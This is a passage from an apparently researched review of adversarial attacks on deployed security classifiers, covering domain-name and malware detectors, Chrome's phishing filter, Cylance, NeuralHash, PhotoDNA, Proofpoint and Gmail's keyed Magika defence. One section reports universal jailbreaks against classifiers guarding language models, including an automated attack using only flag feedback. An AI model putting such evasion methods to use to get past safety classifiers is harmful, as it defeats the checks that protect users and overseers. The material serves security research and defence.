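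Attackers without the weights could still evade the hardened detector. Despite training on 32 white-box attacks, it missed as many names as the original detector had from KhaosDGA and DeceptionDGA, two older methods designed for other models.

In explaining why they published their attack code, Drichel and colleagues write that outsiders can very rarely compute gradients on a model in use, whereas its owner always can. Even if the weights never leak, the hyphen rule gives owners a reason to run white-box tests, because the tests can expose mistakes that attackers might find by luck or by studying similar data. This reason is separate from Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what happens after the enemy learns the design.

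The same result slightly weakens their case for publication. Few attackers can use the gradient attacks, but anyone who reads the paper can use the hyphen rule against a detector whose owner has not hardened it. It is unclear how many other detectors share the weakness. The five versions were trained on the same two sources, and a company whose harmless traffic contained fewer hyphens might have trained a detector without the weakness.

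### Ordinary traffic and ageing

Adversarial training often makes a classifier worse at classifying ordinary inputs. To check for this, the team ran the detectors on 373 million harmless failed lookups that Siemens recorded in April 2019 and about 1.2 million domain names that 46 algorithms generated in the same month. The training data was about 17 months older and came from a different network.

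Hardening slightly raised the average share of generated names caught, from 69.0 to 73.3 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and from 89.5 to 91.5 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The team also tested both detectors on names from 27 algorithms that had appeared after the training data ended. Hardening raised the average share caught from 75.8 to 80.5 per cent, though both detectors missed nearly every name from one algorithm, Chaes.

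Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 373,000 false alarms in that month's traffic. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez reviewed 32 studies of adversarial domain names and say that operators need rates below 0.1 per cent, a requirement most proposed defences ignore. Drichel and colleagues answer that nobody should act on a single name. If an infected computer looks up 100 generated names, the detector flags about 73 of them. A harmless computer gets one flag per 1,000 failed lookups, so counting flags per computer would easily separate the two.

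Drichel and colleagues expect the same counting to catch most of the adversarial attacks. It should work well against LengthDGA, which the hardened detector usually catches. It gives much less protection against an attacker with the weights, who can run the detector privately, discard every name it flags, and use only the rest in the malware. Drichel and colleagues also considered adding a second classifier that reads the full domain name, but attacks adapted to both classifiers reliably evaded them.

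The team called their detectors "remarkably time-robust" based on the 17-month gap, but a longer test gave less favourable results. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained classifiers on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. For one of these, an earlier classifier of the same type as the Aachen detector, the false-negative rate rose from 5.7 to 8.5 per cent and the false-positive rate from 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues took their harmless names from popularity lists, so these rates aren't comparable with those from the Siemens traffic, but the trend suggests that 17 months was too short to show the full effect of ageing. They did not test white-box attacks.

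Lee and colleagues also point out that some botnets produce no failed lookups. If an algorithm generates only a few names a day, the controller can register them all, and a detector that watches failed lookups would miss the botnet entirely. Other malware starts its algorithm only after defenders have shut down its main server, so the detector would miss it until then. Robustness to altered names would not help in either case. Such gaps may be common in this field. *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection* (Cebere, Flueren and colleagues, 2024) checked 38 papers against nine assumptions that practical detection depends on, and concluded that most of the approaches rest on a "fragile basis".

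### Malware detectors that adapt to change

Detectors are usually retrained as they age. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested whether a detector that keeps adapting can also resist attack. Their white-box attacker also has full knowledge of the detector but can manipulate only its inputs. Limiting the attacker to inputs is less natural here, because a detector that retrains every month on new malware learns partly from files that attackers wrote.

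The detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. The team trained it on labelled files from March to May 2024 and on 500 newer files, training it to represent old and new files similarly. They updated it each month from July to November and tested each update on the following month's malware.

The experiment used two attacks. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent, which changed each pixel of the image by at most 2 or 8 shades out of 255. The black-box attack, MalGuise, changes the program itself by redirecting some of its internal calls through added code that does nothing. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect next. The program still works, and the file grows by at most 5 per cent.

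The team trained eight defended detectors, using different combinations of altered old files and altered new files. To compare these fairly with the undefended detector, the team attacked only malware that all nine detectors had caught beforehand. The table gives averages for five of the nine. "Caught" is the share of all unaltered malware that the detector found.

| Training | Evaded by 8-shade attack | Evaded by MalGuise | Caught |
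|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| 2-shade attack on old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| 8-shade attack on old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise on new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, and training against a weak version of an attack gave only partial protection against a stronger one. The detector trained on 2-shade changes let through 3.2 per cent of malware altered by 2 shades, but 75.9 per cent of malware altered by 8. This supports Drichel and colleagues' warning about training against small changes alone.

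The 100 per cent in the first row overstates the danger to the undefended detector, because the gradient attack altered the image and there may be no working program that produces the altered image. Li and colleagues did not turn the altered images back into programs. In the domain study, the equivalent step made a large difference. One attack fooled the first version of the hardened detector with practically all of its altered vectors, but with only 59 per cent of the domain names made from them.

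MalGuise's low success rate against the adaptive detector is not very reassuring either, because it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes. The team suggests that the adaptive detector resists MalGuise because the added code affects only small parts of the image.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness depends on the threat it faces, and that an operator should choose a defence for the attack they expect. This is consistent with the rule that a defence that survives a fully informed attacker also survives an ignorant one, because the rule requires both attackers to have the same powers, and here one edited pixels while the other edited programs. A real white-box attacker could also use the model's weights to guide MalGuise, which the study did not test. Li and colleagues propose running two detectors side by side,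 one trained on each attack, and flagging a file if either detector does. An attacker would then have to fool both at once, but the system would also raise the false alarms of both detectors.

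## Deployed systems: how outsiders learned the insides of classifiers

Li and colleagues trained the malware detectors they attacked, so they already had the weights. Someone attacking a commercial product must first obtain them, and the argument from Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that someone eventually will. Outsiders have described how they learned about the classifiers in several widely used products. Most of these products ran on users' own devices, where outsiders could get at the model. In the other cases they could not, and they worked from the model's outputs.

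### The phishing filter in Chrome

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords. Google's Chrome browser blocks pages on a list of known fakes. To catch new fakes that aren't on the list yet, Chrome also runs a classifier on the user's computer. If a page scores below 0.5, Chrome displays it. Otherwise Chrome sends the address to Google's servers to check whether to block the page. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* in 2016, when more than a billion people were using Chrome.

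They found that it adds up 2,130 weighted rules and converts the total $L$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$L = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_j V_{i,j}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^L}{1 + e^L}.$$

$W_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and each $V_{i,j}$ measures how strongly the page has one of that rule's features, such as a certain phrase or a word in its URL. A rule with two features has no effect unless the page has both. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to $L = 0$.

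The team read the model's weights from the browser's memory with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But Google had hidden the name of each feature by replacing it with its hash, a fixed-length code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original text. An attacker would know that some feature lowered the score by 1.27 without knowing what the feature was.

A hash doesn't stop anyone from guessing the original text, however. The team hashed about 8,000 endings of web addresses, such as ".com", and compared the results with the codes in the model. This revealed 69 features in about five minutes on a desktop computer. Testing phrases from large collections of text in seven languages took 8.8 hours and revealed 292 phrases. Altogether the team identified 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them the full content of 84.8 per cent of the rules.

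The hashes failed for the same reason that Shannon's short ciphertexts reveal their keys. There are endless possible phrases, but a useful phishing filter looks for phrases that occur on real web pages, which anyone can collect. Liang and colleagues concluded that using longer phrases would not help Google much, because an attacker can extract those from the same pages.

They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features typical of honest pages or by removing suspicious ones. Each method got all 100 pages past the classifier, even though they had never identified 194 of its features. Adding six phrases to a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, so $L$ fell from about 6.6 to about −1.

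Google later added a neural network that examines a picture of the page. In 2023, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, by Miao, Feng and colleagues, reported that the old filter was still vulnerable to the 2016 attack. The team had also copied the new network, a file of about 3 megabytes, from the memory of a running browser. Google had stored it in a compact format that doesn't support computing gradients, so the team rebuilt it in one that does and checked that both versions gave the same verdicts on 20 pages. They then changed the appearance of 135 real phishing pages that the network had recognised, trying to keep the changes hard to notice, and all 135 evaded detection.

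Miao and colleagues also tried to fix the network by retraining it on 50 of the altered pages, and it then caught the other 85. This is encouraging, but they had built those 85 pages to evade the old weights. An attacker who copied the retrained network would compute new pages to evade it.

### Cylance's encrypted antivirus model

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to recognise malware it had never seen. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, reverse-engineered it. Cylance had encrypted the model and scrambled the program's code to make it hard to read. But the program had to decrypt the model on the customer's computer, so it also contained the key.

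The researchers, who described themselves as "not AI experts", wrote a small program that passed the encrypted model to Cylance's own code and got back a score for any file they chose. They did not need the key at this stage. They could then follow the calculation step by step, and they learned some of the design from patents and public talks.

Cylance's model used 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. The company also kept a short list of program families that could override the network's verdict, probably to correct earlier mistakes, and one of them was a popular video game. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to associate text from that game with harmless files. They bought the game, copied the text out of its main file and added it to the end of a well-known hacking tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale where 1,000 is the most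 harmless. A shortened list of the same text, sometimes added more than once, got 88.54 per cent of 384 malicious files past the network.

The attack changes only the input, by adding text to the end of a file, so it falls within the threat model of Drichel and colleagues. It also resembles their hyphen rule. Once someone with access to the model had found the weakness, an attacker needed only a copy of the game to exploit it.

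Skylight published its bypass on 18 July, and Cylance sent customers a patch on 21 July, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019) reports that Skylight had not warned the company beforehand. Cylance said the attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time in its own tests. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest.

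The repair took only three days, although earlier sections described such repairs as slow and expensive, but it was limited. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the published text, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the classifier through the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the original attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not verify this.

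### Models inside mobile apps

Cylance's difficulty with encryption is a general one. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of learned models in mobile apps, found that 41 per cent of the apps with such models did not protect them. The researchers also used unsophisticated methods to extract models from 66 per cent of the protected apps they analysed. Many apps left a decrypted model in memory long after they needed it. Developers also reuse each other's models. The researchers extracted models from 18 apps and found the same models, with the same protection, in 347.

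Few of these apps were built to stop criminals, so the study is better evidence about how well encryption hides a model than about security classifiers. On encryption, it is also better evidence than the Chrome and Cylance cases, because it counts failures as well as successes.

Working out how a security product reaches its decisions used to take scarce skills. The security consultancy TrustedSec argues in *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* that language models have sharply reduced the time and skill needed. TrustedSec sells security advice, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. If the claim is right, the cases from 2016 to 2021 understate how easily outsiders can now learn the workings of a shipped model.

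### Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on their way to its iCloud storage service against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The check relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash. Ordinary hashes change completely when the input changes slightly, whereas a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. NeuralHash uses a neural network $M$ to turn a picture $x$ into 128 numbers, combines these into 96 totals with a fixed table of weights $B$, and keeps only the sign of each total:

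$$h_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (B\,M(x))_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Together with the list, this works as a classifier with two answers, match and no match.

The code for Apple's NeuralHash image-hashing system was already on people's iPhones. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) collects news reports that a developer published a working reconstruction on 18 August, about two weeks after Apple's announcement, and that within hours someone else had made two different pictures with the same hash.

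Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, copied the network and the table from a Mac and attacked them with gradients. They found that small changes to a picture could alter its hash and so prevent a match. They could also force a false match, which might get an innocent person reported. Without the real list, they made one from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They tried to give 10,000 unrelated photographs the same hash as one of the dog pictures and succeeded with 90.81 per cent.

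Apple replied that the published version was generic and not the final one, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports. Apple also said it had intended researchers to be able to inspect NeuralHash. An account would come under review only after 30 matches, and a second hash with a secret design, run on Apple's servers, would then check the pictures before a person saw them.

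Apple was therefore open about the part on the phone and relied on secrecy for the part on its servers. The secret second check is a reasonable defense against false matches, but it doesn't prevent evasion, because a picture that fails to match on the phone never reaches it.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, as KSL NewsRadio reported in *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. Apple later explained that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to mass surveillance, according to IAPP's summary, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

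They tested how often the hashes of unaltered photographs match by accident. A set of $n$ pictures contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, and two random 96-bit hashes agree with probability $2^{-96}$, so the first match should appear at around $2^{48}$ pictures. With photographs of faces, they found several matches after about $2^{16}$, or 65,000. They needed a working copy of NeuralHash, which they took from an iPhone, but did not need to understand its design. Apple reproduced all their results.

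Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can do without seeing inside the network. Bhatia and Meng (2022: *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple’s NeuralHash*) noticed that NeuralHash behaves almost like a weighted sum, and used this to evade it with black-box attacks. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024: *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*) found that NeuralHash and two similar systems resist black-box attacks under realistic constraints.

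One of those two is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009 and more than 150 organisations use. Its secret was a formula, not the weights of a learned model, and it leaked in stages. Microsoft never published the formula, but leaked code later let outsiders compute the hash of any picture without knowing how the calculation worked. In March 2026, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) gave a mathematical description of a function that produced identical outputs on a large set of test images.

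Earlier attacks on PhotoDNA needed hours on many machines to produce pictures whose hashes nearly matched. Because they knew the formula, Deryck and colleagues could produce exact matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop. They also made pictures that look like the original but have a very different hash. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time. Secrecy had given PhotoDNA's users some protection for about 17 years, but the more than 150 organisations that rely on PhotoDNA now need a replacement or a second line of defence.

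### Learning from answers alone

Proofpoint sells a filter that companies use to screen their email. The filter used to write its scores into each message's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An outsider could see these scores by emailing a nonexistent address at a customer's company, because some customers' mail servers returned the message with the header attached.

Researchers at Silent Break Security collected such scores and trained a neural network to predict one of them from the words in a message, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a public case record. They never had Proofpoint's weights, but their copy showed them which words raised or lowered the score, and they used this to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. They presented the work at the DerbyCon conference in 2019, according to the vulnerability database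 AVID (2023).

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem low-severity. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result that did not itself block spam, that most customers also used a newer engine tailored to each recipient, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses and said they could also remove the scores from their headers.

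These points limit what the attack achieved, but they don't quite contradict the case record. A copy helps an attacker as long as the words it identifies keep their effect, and the response does not measure how quickly they lost it. The advice about headers was probably the more useful part of the response, since it cut off access to the scores.

The Silent Break copy was approximate. Outsiders can copy a linear model exactly from its scores, as with the invented spam filter that reported its totals. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with models hosted by Amazon and another company. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ and converts it into a score $s$ in the same way as Chrome's filter. An attacker can undo the conversion:

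$$\ln\frac{s}{1 - s} = w \cdot x + b.$$

This recovers the total for each query, and $n + 1$ suitable queries are enough to find the $n$ weights and the constant $b$.

Neural networks are harder to copy exactly, but copying them is getting easier. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) recovered nearly a million weights of an image classifier from its output labels alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller language models for less than $20. That is only one of many layers, and a modern language model has billions of weights.

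### Classifiers that guard language models

Developers use classifiers to screen a language model's inputs and outputs, for example to stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Some publish the classifier's weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced in 2023. Anyone can download it and compute its gradients, so every attacker is potentially a white-box attacker. If an operator trains it further in private, the new weights are secret, but attackers can still practise on the closely related public model.

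OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also has public weights. It judges each message by a written policy that the operator supplies and can keep private. The policy is easy to replace, though an attacker may be able to guess much of it from what the system blocks.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its constitutional classifiers on its own servers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the guarded chatbot without access to the weights. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

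The tested version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 the company described a successor that needs less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of testing.

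A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Their automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. It had no access to weights or scores and relied only on whether the classifier flagged each attempt. Keeping the weights secret was therefore not enough to protect either system from an attacker willing to make many attempts.

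The attack set off many flags before it succeeded, and the researchers recommend that operators look for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. Someone attacking Llama Guard can practise unseen on their own copy, so being able to see an attack in progress is probably the main benefit of keeping such a classifier on a server.

None of these tests measured how well the constitutional classifiers would resist an attacker who had their weights. An operator who followed the advice in earlier sections would also want that figure, and only Anthropic can give testers the access needed to measure it.

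### Secrets that held

The table separates the products whose models outsiders copied from those where they managed with less.

| Product | What outsiders had | Time on record | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's first filter | All weights, 81% of the features | Hours to guess the features | Added a second classifier; the first was still vulnerable in 2023 |
| Chrome's image classifier | Whole model | Not stated | Not stated |
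| Cylance | Whole model | Not stated | Patched in three days |
| NeuralHash | Whole model | About two weeks after the announcement | Pointed to a secret second check; later dropped the plan |
| PhotoDNA | Code that computes the hash, later an equivalent formula | About 17 years to the formula | Began discussions with the researchers |
| Proofpoint | Scores | Not stated | Advised customers to stop revealing scores |
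| Constitutional classifiers | Verdicts | One week in the public challenge | Built a successor |

The cases involving software on users' devices are consistent with the study of mobile apps. Encryption, scrambled code and hashed names delayed people who wanted the model but did not stop them. A company that ships a classifier should assume that attackers can read it.

We can't estimate from these cases how often a model kept on a server leaks, because a team that fails to copy a bank's fraud detector usually has nothing to publish. Five known leaks might come from ten attempts or from a thousand. The published cases may also undercount leaks, since a criminal who copies a model has every reason to keep quiet about it and the owner may never find out. Google addressed the risk of leaks in Gmail with a classifier that should remain useful even after its weights leak, because it also depends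 on a small secret key.

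## Deployed system: Gmail's file-type classifier and its secret key

Google had already published this classifier's weights, so nobody had to extract them. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network that identifies a file's type. It takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file and picks the most likely of 113 types, such as PDF or JavaScript. It averaged 99 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, and its weights take up about 1 megabyte. By late 2025 people were downloading it more than a million times a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

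Gmail first scans each attachment for signs of known malware. Several file-type detectors, including Magika, then determine which specialised scanner examines it, because running every scanner on every file would take too many resources. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that looks for a different kind of malware. Magika's mistakes can therefore help attackers, which makes it a security-relevant classifier even though it does not judge whether a file is malicious.

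Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might use the public weights to work out which bytes to change. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this on Gmail. They sent several files through Gmail and found that its classifier behaved like the public model, and the two had identical weights. White-box access is usually a pessimistic assumption, but here anyone with an internet connection could have it. The team had Gmail's permission, sent malware only to their own accounts, and did not publish their attack code.

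### Five bytes, then thirteen

The team adapted a method that two of its members, Nasr and Carlini, had helped develop for finding text that makes language models misbehave. The adapted method uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries replacements, keeps the one that most increases the model's error, and repeats. They ran it on 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether the altered files would still open, changing 5 bytes made Magika misclassify 90 per cent of the files.

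Magika takes only 1,536 bytes from any file, so the attack's five changed bytes made up about 0.3 per cent of the model's input. That share is similar to those in other adversarial attacks, even though five bytes are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes.

Many of these altered files would have been useless to an attacker, for example because the attack had overwritten the opening bytes that identify a PDF. The team therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes that programs ignore, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded. The team confirmed that the malware still worked in the files they used to demonstrate the attack on Gmail, but did not check this for every format.

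In that demonstration, Gmail delivered an altered malicious PDF to a second account that the team controlled. The file also had to get past Gmail's other file-type detectors and its rules about file extensions. It arrived without its usual extension, so some recipients' computers would not have been able to open it automatically. The attack fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time, but the share of malware that would have reached an inbox was probably much lower.

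The number of changed bytes measures how hard an attack is, but a real attacker can change any number of bytes as long as the malware still works. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the beginning of the file. Raising the required number of changed bytes from 13 to 50 therefore does not make the attack impractical. The byte counts are more useful for comparing defences.

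### Secret copies with the same mistakes

Google could have left the public model unchanged and run a different, secret one in Gmail. The team tested several ways of making the secret model differ from the public one. They assumed that the attacker knew the defence and the training code, and could collect similar files and train substitute models. They also assumed that the attacker did not have the secret model's weights or the random choices that produced them.

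The simplest way is to train the same network again from a new random starting point. When the team computed changes to 10 bytes on one substitute, those changes fooled the secret model only 35 per cent of the time. But changes chosen to fool many substitutes at once succeeded almost as often as a direct attack. This supports the earlier argument that weights make a poor key, because a retrained model makes many of the same mistakes.

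Changing the architecture helped more against an attacker with one substitute. The attacker could train substitutes with various numbers and sizes of layers, and attacks on all of them together transferred better. Nasr and colleagues note that this does not guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

The defender can also hide which bytes the model takes from each file. In this test, the secret model still used 1,536 bytes, but from positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. An attacker who trained as many as 4,096 substitutes with different positions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. It took less work to send the secret model specially made files, infer the likely positions from its outputs, and train substitutes for those positions only. A slightly wrong guess also helps, because if the attacker misplaces a 512-byte stretch by one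 byte, 511 of the bytes are still right.

Adversarial training did not depend on a secret in the same way. The team trained the secret model on files in which an attack had changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. This helped against attacks of the same size, but attacks that changed more bytes than those used in training almost always succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 per cent with 10-byte training, and below 90 per cent with 15-byte training. Gmail's scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If these rates held there, a drop of two percentage points would mean two billion more mistakes per hundred billion files.

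The last of these defences makes the public model a poor guide to the secret one. The defender starts with the secret model $f_\theta$ and trains a public version $f_{\theta'}$ to minimise

$$J(\theta', x, y) + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta', x, y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second penalises it when its gradient points in the same direction as the secret model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An attacker who follows the public gradient then tends to change the wrong bytes. But attackers who know about the defence can train more models with the same formula and attack them together, which again made the attack much more effective.

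### One round of encryption

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the file before classifying it. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a widely used cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. It substitutes, rearranges and mixes the bytes under a secret key, and repeats this for at least ten rounds. Gmail's new classifier applies a single round to each of the 96 blocks that make up its input. If $E_K$ is this scrambling under key $K$, the classifier computes

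$$h(x) = f_\theta\big(E_K(x)\big),$$

and Google trains $f_\theta$ on files scrambled with the same key.

Full encryption would make the classifier useless. The first 16 bytes of two PDFs may differ only in one digit of a version number. After ten rounds of AES, the two blocks would have no recognisable similarity, so the network could not learn that both belong to PDFs. In a single standard round, changing one byte of a block alters only four of its sixteen bytes, so the blocks stay partly alike. The team found that one round reduced accuracy only slightly, but adding more rounds reduced it significantly. Keyed classifiers generally face this conflict, because the network needs some of the patterns that a strong cipher is designed to destroy.

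To test the defence, the team trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key $K_i$ and weights $\theta_i$, and searched for one altered file $x'$ that would fool them all:

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; \frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} J\big(\theta_i, E_{K_i}(x'), y\big).$$

Averaging in this way had defeated several randomised defences described earlier, but it achieved little here because few changes work under most keys. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Some of those successes may not have depended on the substitutes, since changing many bytes at random can also cause the new model to misclassify a file. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

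Nasr and colleagues claim only that, with this defence, having the public model no longer helps anyone attack the secret one. They accept that attacks computed on unrelated models might still transfer. They also suspect that the defence works well because file types differ so much that a network can tell them apart even after scrambling. It might reduce accuracy far more in a harder task, such as distinguishing malicious programs from harmless ones.

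### Judging the key

A legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. Google can generate a new AES key instantly, but the network was trained on files scrambled with the old one, so changing the key requires training a new network. Training the original Magika took six days and 21 hours on one graphics card. Fratantonio and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because Google can automate the whole process. Google reports that the training data has since grown to more than 3 terabytes, but the company can also use more hardware.

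Google could avoid the delay by training spare models in advance, each with its own key, and switching to one when it suspects a leak. Replacing the key would then be reasonably easy, because Google would only have to replace a small file on its own servers. Without spare models, Gmail might have to rely on a compromised key for days, which falls far short of Kerckhoffs's requirement that correspondents be able to change the key at will.

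Replacing the key also protects better than ordinary retraining, because attacks computed on one model often worked on another that differed only in its random starting point. The test with 512 substitutes suggests that attacks prepared under old keys would rarely work under a new one, so a leaked model should become much less useful to attackers once Google changes the key.

It is less clear whether an attacker could extract the key. One round of AES is a very weak cipher, and an attacker with a few blocks in both plain and encrypted form could work out the key. Gmail's attackers never see the encrypted blocks, but they can email files to themselves and see which ones arrive, which gives them some information about the classifier's outputs. The team used test files to narrow down the hidden byte positions in the earlier defence, but report no similar attempt to recover the AES key.

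An attacker who can query the classifier many times may not need the key, because they can try random changes and keep those that help. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search of this kind could defeat the defence, and that so could an attacker with full access to the system.

The attackers in the test lacked both the key and the new model's weights, so the results do not show how much protection the key alone would provide if the weights leaked. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when the enemy has everything except the key. Google could measure the key's protection by giving testers the new weights but not the key.

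### Keys for pictures

An earlier study, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), did include this test. AprilPyone and Kiya divided each picture into small blocks and transformed every block in the same secret way before classifying the picture. They cited both conditions for a secret and said that the defender could replace the key by retraining. Their white-box attacker knew the weights and the method but not the key.

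They tried three transformations. One shuffles the numbers in each block, another inverts half of them, so that bright becomes dark, and the third encrypts half of them. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and three colours, each block has 48 numbers. The key to the shuffling is one of $48!$ possible orders. In the other two versions, it determines which 24 numbers to change, so there are

$$\binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13}$$

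possibilities. The table shows their results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where an undefended network was 95.5 per cent accurate.

| Transformation | Possible keys | Accuracy without attack | Attack success with a guessed key | Attack success after a key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | about $10^{61}$ | 91.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Inverting half | about $3 \times 10^{13}$ | 93.4% | 4.6% | 77.8% |
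| Encrypting half | about $3 \times 10^{13}$ | 92.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

For the last column, the attacker started with a random key and used the stolen weights to measure the network's accuracy on a batch of pictures under that key. The attacker then swapped two entries of the key, kept the swap if accuracy improved, and went on to the next pair. Ten passes through all the pairs take at most 11,280 swaps, a tiny fraction of the number of possible keys. This worked against inversion because a partly correct key gave partly correct answers, so the attacker could tell when the search was getting closer.

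Encryption resisted the search and inversion didn't, although both had the same number of keys, so the number of keys can't explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on whether a nearly correct key helps an attacker. The inventors of the defence designed the search themselves, and it was simple, so its failure against shuffling and encryption is only weak evidence that a better search would fail too.

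AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that attackers could not see how the network responded to pictures transformed with the correct key, but an attacker who submits pictures to a working system normally can. Later versions of the defence try to stop such attackers by training several networks, each with its own key. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), the system averages the answers of at least three networks, chosen at random for each picture, so that an attacker gets inconsistent feedback.

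*Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested an ensemble of this kind with four networks. A gradient attack failed when the attacker knew none of the keys or only one. When the attacker knew all four, choosing networks at random gave almost no extra protection.

### Two keys that attackers could do without

AI-Guardian, a defence that its inventors presented at a leading security conference in 2023, also classified pictures. The defender publishes a network $f$ but keeps three things secret: a mask $M$, a pattern $Z$ and a reordering $P$ of the class labels. The mask marks which pixels the defender replaces with the pattern. The network learns to give such pictures reordered labels, and the defender then restores the right ones:

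$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(Mx + (1 - M)Z)\big).$$

AI-Guardian's inventors argued that attackers would have to hack the server to get the secret. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all of it by studying the public network and sending pictures to the defended system, which returned its scores. To find the mask, he changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed the same, the system was replacing that pixel. This takes 785 queries for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. He worked out the reordering of the labels from the public network alone, and could then calculate the pattern from the queries he had already made.

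Carlini, who later worked on the Gmail study, tested the method on 100 networks with different secrets and recovered every secret perfectly. On the inventors' own models, robustness fell from a claimed 98 per cent to 8 per cent, and the inventors accepted the result. Replacing the secret was not easy either, because the inventors suggested trying different patterns but never specified the set of possible ones, so there was no mechanical way to choose a new one.

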